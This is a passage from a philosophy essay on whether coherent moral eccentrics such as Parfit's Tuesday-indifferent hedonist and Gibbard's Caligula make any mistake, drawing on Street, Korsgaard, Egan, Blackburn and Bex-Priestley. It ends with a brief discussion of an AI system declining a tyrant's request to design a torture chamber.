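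Caligula's cruelty may make us want to find a mistake in him whether or not there is one. Parfit described a hedonist who harms only himself. He cares equally about his pains and pleasures on all future days except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the operation on Tuesday will hurt more, that he himself will feel it, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar.

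In Parfit's version, the man minds pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives, and this makes him easy to exploit. Suppose he has a mild operation booked for Wednesday. On Sunday he pays $10 to exchange it for a severe one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he pays another $10 to change back. He now has his original appointment and $20 less, much like Francene with her ticket to New York.

To remove this conflict, we can suppose that he doesn't mind Tuesday's pain on Tuesday either, and never regrets it afterwards. His preferences then stay the same all week. He objects only to pain on the other six days, and doesn't think pain is bad simply because of how it feels. If he did, he would be wrong by his own standards, since pain feels no better on a Tuesday. As it is, none of the mistakes in the list applies to him.

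Parfit nevertheless calls his indifference irrational. He has no objection to unusual tastes, such as a love of cold showers, and he thinks wanting parsley to be on the moon is an excellent whim. But he thinks it irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason, and the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is not a reason. He says the same about a man who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home and does nothing for those a quarter of a mile further away.

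This argument assumes that people can have reasons to care about something whatever their motives, which Williams denied. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit replied that if there can be no such reasons for caring, there can be none for believing either, and we might as well give up philosophy and science. But the man's belief that the bottle contains gin is false if it contains petrol, however happy he is with the belief. Indifference to Tuesdays can't be false in that way, because it doesn't describe anything.

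In the same interview, Parfit compared this man to ordinary people who postpone an ordeal although they know that waiting will make it worse. He thinks they have a less obviously arbitrary version of the same fault. However, people who put off the dentist usually regret it, and many think at the time that they should go. We can criticize them as we criticized Alex, by appealing to what else they care about. We cannot criticize the man who never regrets his Tuesdays in this way, because he has no other concern we could appeal to.

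### What such people would really be like

Street defends the claim that these eccentrics make no mistake partly by imagining them in more detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disputes her defence, explains that she distinguishes two versions of Parfit's man. In one, his concern about pain returns when Tuesday begins, so on Monday he plots to make sure he will suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. It is almost as if someone else took over his body once a week, and we may be reacting to the harm he does to that person.

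If his indifference to pain lasts through Tuesday, he stays calm during the operation, like a Buddhist monk detached from the pain of hot coals. He may not really suffer, so his choice no longer looks so irrational. Street calls a man like this Indy, and supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history gave him this weekly cycle. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell when it was Tuesday because he would stop minding pain.

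*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy may prefer to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, which is sensible. To find out whether he is indifferent to Tuesdays as such, we can offer him a choice. He can have a machine give him the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, while making him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or he can wait until Wednesday and suffer only moderately. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

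So Street's description of Indy doesn't explain away every version of the example. But the objection doesn't identify a mistake in the man who chooses Tuesday, and he is very hard to imagine. If the government swapped the names of Tuesday and Wednesday, he would want to rebook his operation. If he had the operation on a ship crossing the International Date Line, he would dread the agony on one side of the line and not care about it on the other. Almost anyone who claimed to feel this way would probably take it back after a few such questions. We therefore have good reason to suspect that an apparent eccentric we meet is confused, but that suspicion is much less useful for judging a man we have defined as free of confusion.

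Gibbard's Caligula is just as strange. Real tyrants enjoy power, want admiration and fear death, but this Caligula cares about none of these things for their own sake. He would abdicate if his successor would torture more people, and he would run an excellent hospital for thirty years if that let him hurt more patients. Street thinks that people have similar reasons only because they share a human nature, which could have been different. Guardo quotes her as attributing this to "contingent similarities in people's evaluative starting points and circumstances".

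### Does acting commit Caligula to anything?

Kantian constructivists think that a coherent Caligula is impossible, because anyone who acts at all is already committed to certain values. Christine Korsgaard's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Once they have asked, they need a reason before they can go on.
2. They can have reasons only if they value themselves under some description, such as parent, doctor or emperor.
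3. They need such a description because they are human, meaning that they reflect and need reasons. Their humanity is therefore the source of their reasons.
4. So anyone who acts must value their own humanity.

Korsgaard accepts that this doesn't yet show that people have obligations to one another, and she also argues that valuing one's own humanity requires valuing other people's. If both arguments succeed, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he tortures someone. We could then show him his mistake without appealing to values that exist independently of people. Guardo points out that this would still not make morality objective. Certain moral judgments would be true from every possible standpoint, but their truth would still depend on standpoints.

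Humean constructivists, including Street, think that what people have reason to do depends on what they happen to value, and that acting commits them to very little. Street asks what "must" means in the fourth step. It could mean that there is a reason to value humanity whatever anyone's attitudes are, but constructivists reject independent truths of this kind. Or it could mean that people who don't value their humanity don't count as agents. In that case, if Caligula doesn't value his, he isn't an agent by this definition, but he breaks no rule. David Enoch makes a related objection by imagining someone who doesn't mind how philosophers classify them and asks why they should want to be an agent.

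A Kantian can reply that some things are necessary for pursuing any aim. Even someone who intends to commit suicide has to stay alive long enough to do it. Street accepts that people have reason to take the necessary means to their ends, so she should accept that every agent has reason to value these things. Alan Gewirth argued for morality along these lines.

This reply applies to Caligula, since he needs his life and freedom. But he values them only as he values his instruments of torture, and he would give up his life if his death would cause more suffering than he could cause by living. The reply also gives him no reason to protect anyone else's life. If he needs freedom to act, it doesn't obviously follow that he is inconsistent when he locks other people up. To show that he is, the Kantian still needs the argument from one's own humanity to everyone else's, which is the step a Humean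 is least likely to accept.

Street herself thinks that one conclusion, that constructivism is true, follows from every standpoint. Her argument starts from the fact that natural selection influenced what people value. Realists might say that this influence had nothing to do with independent truths about value, but then they should expect most of our values to be wrong. They might instead say that evolution made us good at detecting such truths, but a simpler explanation of why we have our values is that people who held them had more surviving children.

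Guardo replies that this argument relies on standards for belief, such as a preference for simpler scientific explanations, and that Street thinks those standards also depend on a person's standpoint. Guardo imagines Shannon, who doesn't accept these standards and so can remain a realist without going wrong by her own, though Guardo thinks actual realists do accept them. If Guardo is right about Shannon, people can be coherent eccentrics about evidence as well as value. Shannon could still be wrong in a way that Caligula isn't, because realism may be false even if nothing she accepts gives her a reason to abandon it.

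### Could Mary be like Caligula?

Mary, the shop owner, thinks it is wrong to torture innocent people. Caligula is just as confident that it is right. Can Mary coherently suspect that her own values are the mistaken ones, and that she could never correct them?

On Blackburn's account, Mary's doubt about a moral view is a fear that it would not survive improvement. Bex-Priestley pictures the improvement as a series of people. Mary would most like to be in the position of Irene, who is better informed than she is. Irene may have her own ideal, Jon, and so on until someone reaches Edna, who doesn't want to change at all. When Mary doubts her view, she thinks Edna might not share it. If the series never ends, Mary can ask whether there is a point after which nobody changes their mind.

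Andy Egan asked in 2007 what expressivists should say about views that survive this whole process. He calls a view stable if it would survive every change that the person who holds it would regard as an improvement. A fundamental error is a view that is stable and also false. Egan argued that the following claims cannot all be true, and that they cause trouble for an expressivist who, like Blackburn, wants to preserve ordinary moral thinking:

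1. There is no kind of moral error that others can make but that I can rule out in my own case without looking at any evidence.
2. A person's stable moral views can be mistaken.
3. I can rule out, without looking at any evidence, that my own stable moral views are mistaken.

The first claim reflects Blackburn's thought that it would be smug to exempt oneself. The example of Caligula makes the second plausible. Egan derives the third from Blackburn's account of doubt. If Mary thinks that one of her views may be mistaken, she thinks that some improvement might make her give it up. But if the view is stable, no change she regards as an improvement would make her give it up. She can still think that Caligula's stable view is mistaken, because she judges it by the improvements she admires, not by those he admires.

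Blackburn replied that Egan had confused two claims. The first is that a view must be true if nothing Mary could recognize as an improvement would undermine it. The second is that a view must be true if no real improvement would undermine it. Blackburn accepts only the second, but Egan's argument depends on the first.

Sebastian Köhler objected that Blackburn still hadn't said what state of mind Mary is in when she thinks "I might be stably mistaken". She would have to believe that no change she approves of will shake her view, and also approve of a change that she thinks might shake it, which Köhler considered inconsistent.

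Michael Ridge disagreed, because people often believe that something will happen while admitting that it might not. Mary believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, but she allows a tiny chance that the earth will stop turning. In the same way, she can believe that her view is stable and admit that it might not be. She contradicts herself only if she is completely certain that it is stable, and Ridge thinks anyone that certain is already smug, expressivist or not.

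Bex-Priestley argues that the problem returns even if Mary is modest. She may have no idea whether her view about torture is stable, but as an expressivist she has to say that if it is stable, it is true. Otherwise she would have to accept that a contradiction is possible, namely that the changes she approves of would overturn her view and that no such changes could. A realist can say "my view may be stable and false", but Mary can't coherently suspect this of any of her moral views, though she can still doubt each of them.

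She then has to reject one of Egan's first two claims. She could reject the second by hoping that everyone's improvements eventually lead to Edna, or by saying that Caligula's judgments are correct for him. Bex-Priestley can't believe that Caligula speaks the truth, so rejects the first claim instead. On this view, Mary knows in advance that she can correct her own mistakes, but she has to get to know other people before she can say the same of them. Bex-Priestley has never met anyone who seems beyond correction, and thinks ordinary moral doubt can continue as before.

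Bex-Priestley even counts this as an advantage over realism. Realists have to explain why they can detect moral facts and Caligula can't, while expressivists can answer that they cannot coherently think otherwise. But an expressivist Caligula could give the same answer about himself. Bex-Priestley says that certain qualities make someone a decent moral inquirer, and that Caligula lacks them. Mary can accept this, but Caligula would presumably list different qualities. Both are coherent in their confidence, but neither can use it to persuade the other.

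### When a principal has nothing left to correct

Suppose Caligula tells an AI system to design a torture chamber. On Street's view, his aim isn't an error by any standard that applies to him. An expressivist can sincerely call it wrong, but this expresses opposition and doesn't offer Caligula a correction he would accept. If the system told him that deep down he wanted something kinder, that would be false. It could still refuse to help him, and other people could take away his instruments or lock him up. They would have their own reasons for doing so and wouldn't need to show him he was mistaken.

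But a principal who seems beyond correction is very unlikely to be like Caligula, who has considered every objection. Some people's views are stable in Egan's sense only because they don't regard any change as an improvement. If Alex refused to discuss his smoking ever again, no argument would move him, but he might still be wrong about how much his health matters to him. A principal who refuses to listen to objections hasn't shown that their value would survive them.

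Even a principal who listens can consider only objections that someone has thought of. Suppose one in a hundred possible objections would overturn a value. If the principal considers fifty, chosen at random, the value has about a 61% chance of surviving them all (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). What counts as surviving also depends on the reflection procedure, and Martin found no procedure with the authority to settle the question.

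It makes more sense to keep asking questions. The man in Parfit's example who helps only people within a mile of his home might say that this is just how he is. An adviser could ask what he would do if a new survey showed that an old friend's flooded house was twenty yards beyond the limit. If he would still help her, he cares about something besides distance, and he can ask whether that is also a reason to help the strangers on her street. If he wouldn't, the adviser has ruled out one possible mistake and can ask another question.

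People can oppose what a principal wants before they finish looking for a mistake in it. If someone orders a torture chamber, others can refuse to build it and look for his mistake afterwards.
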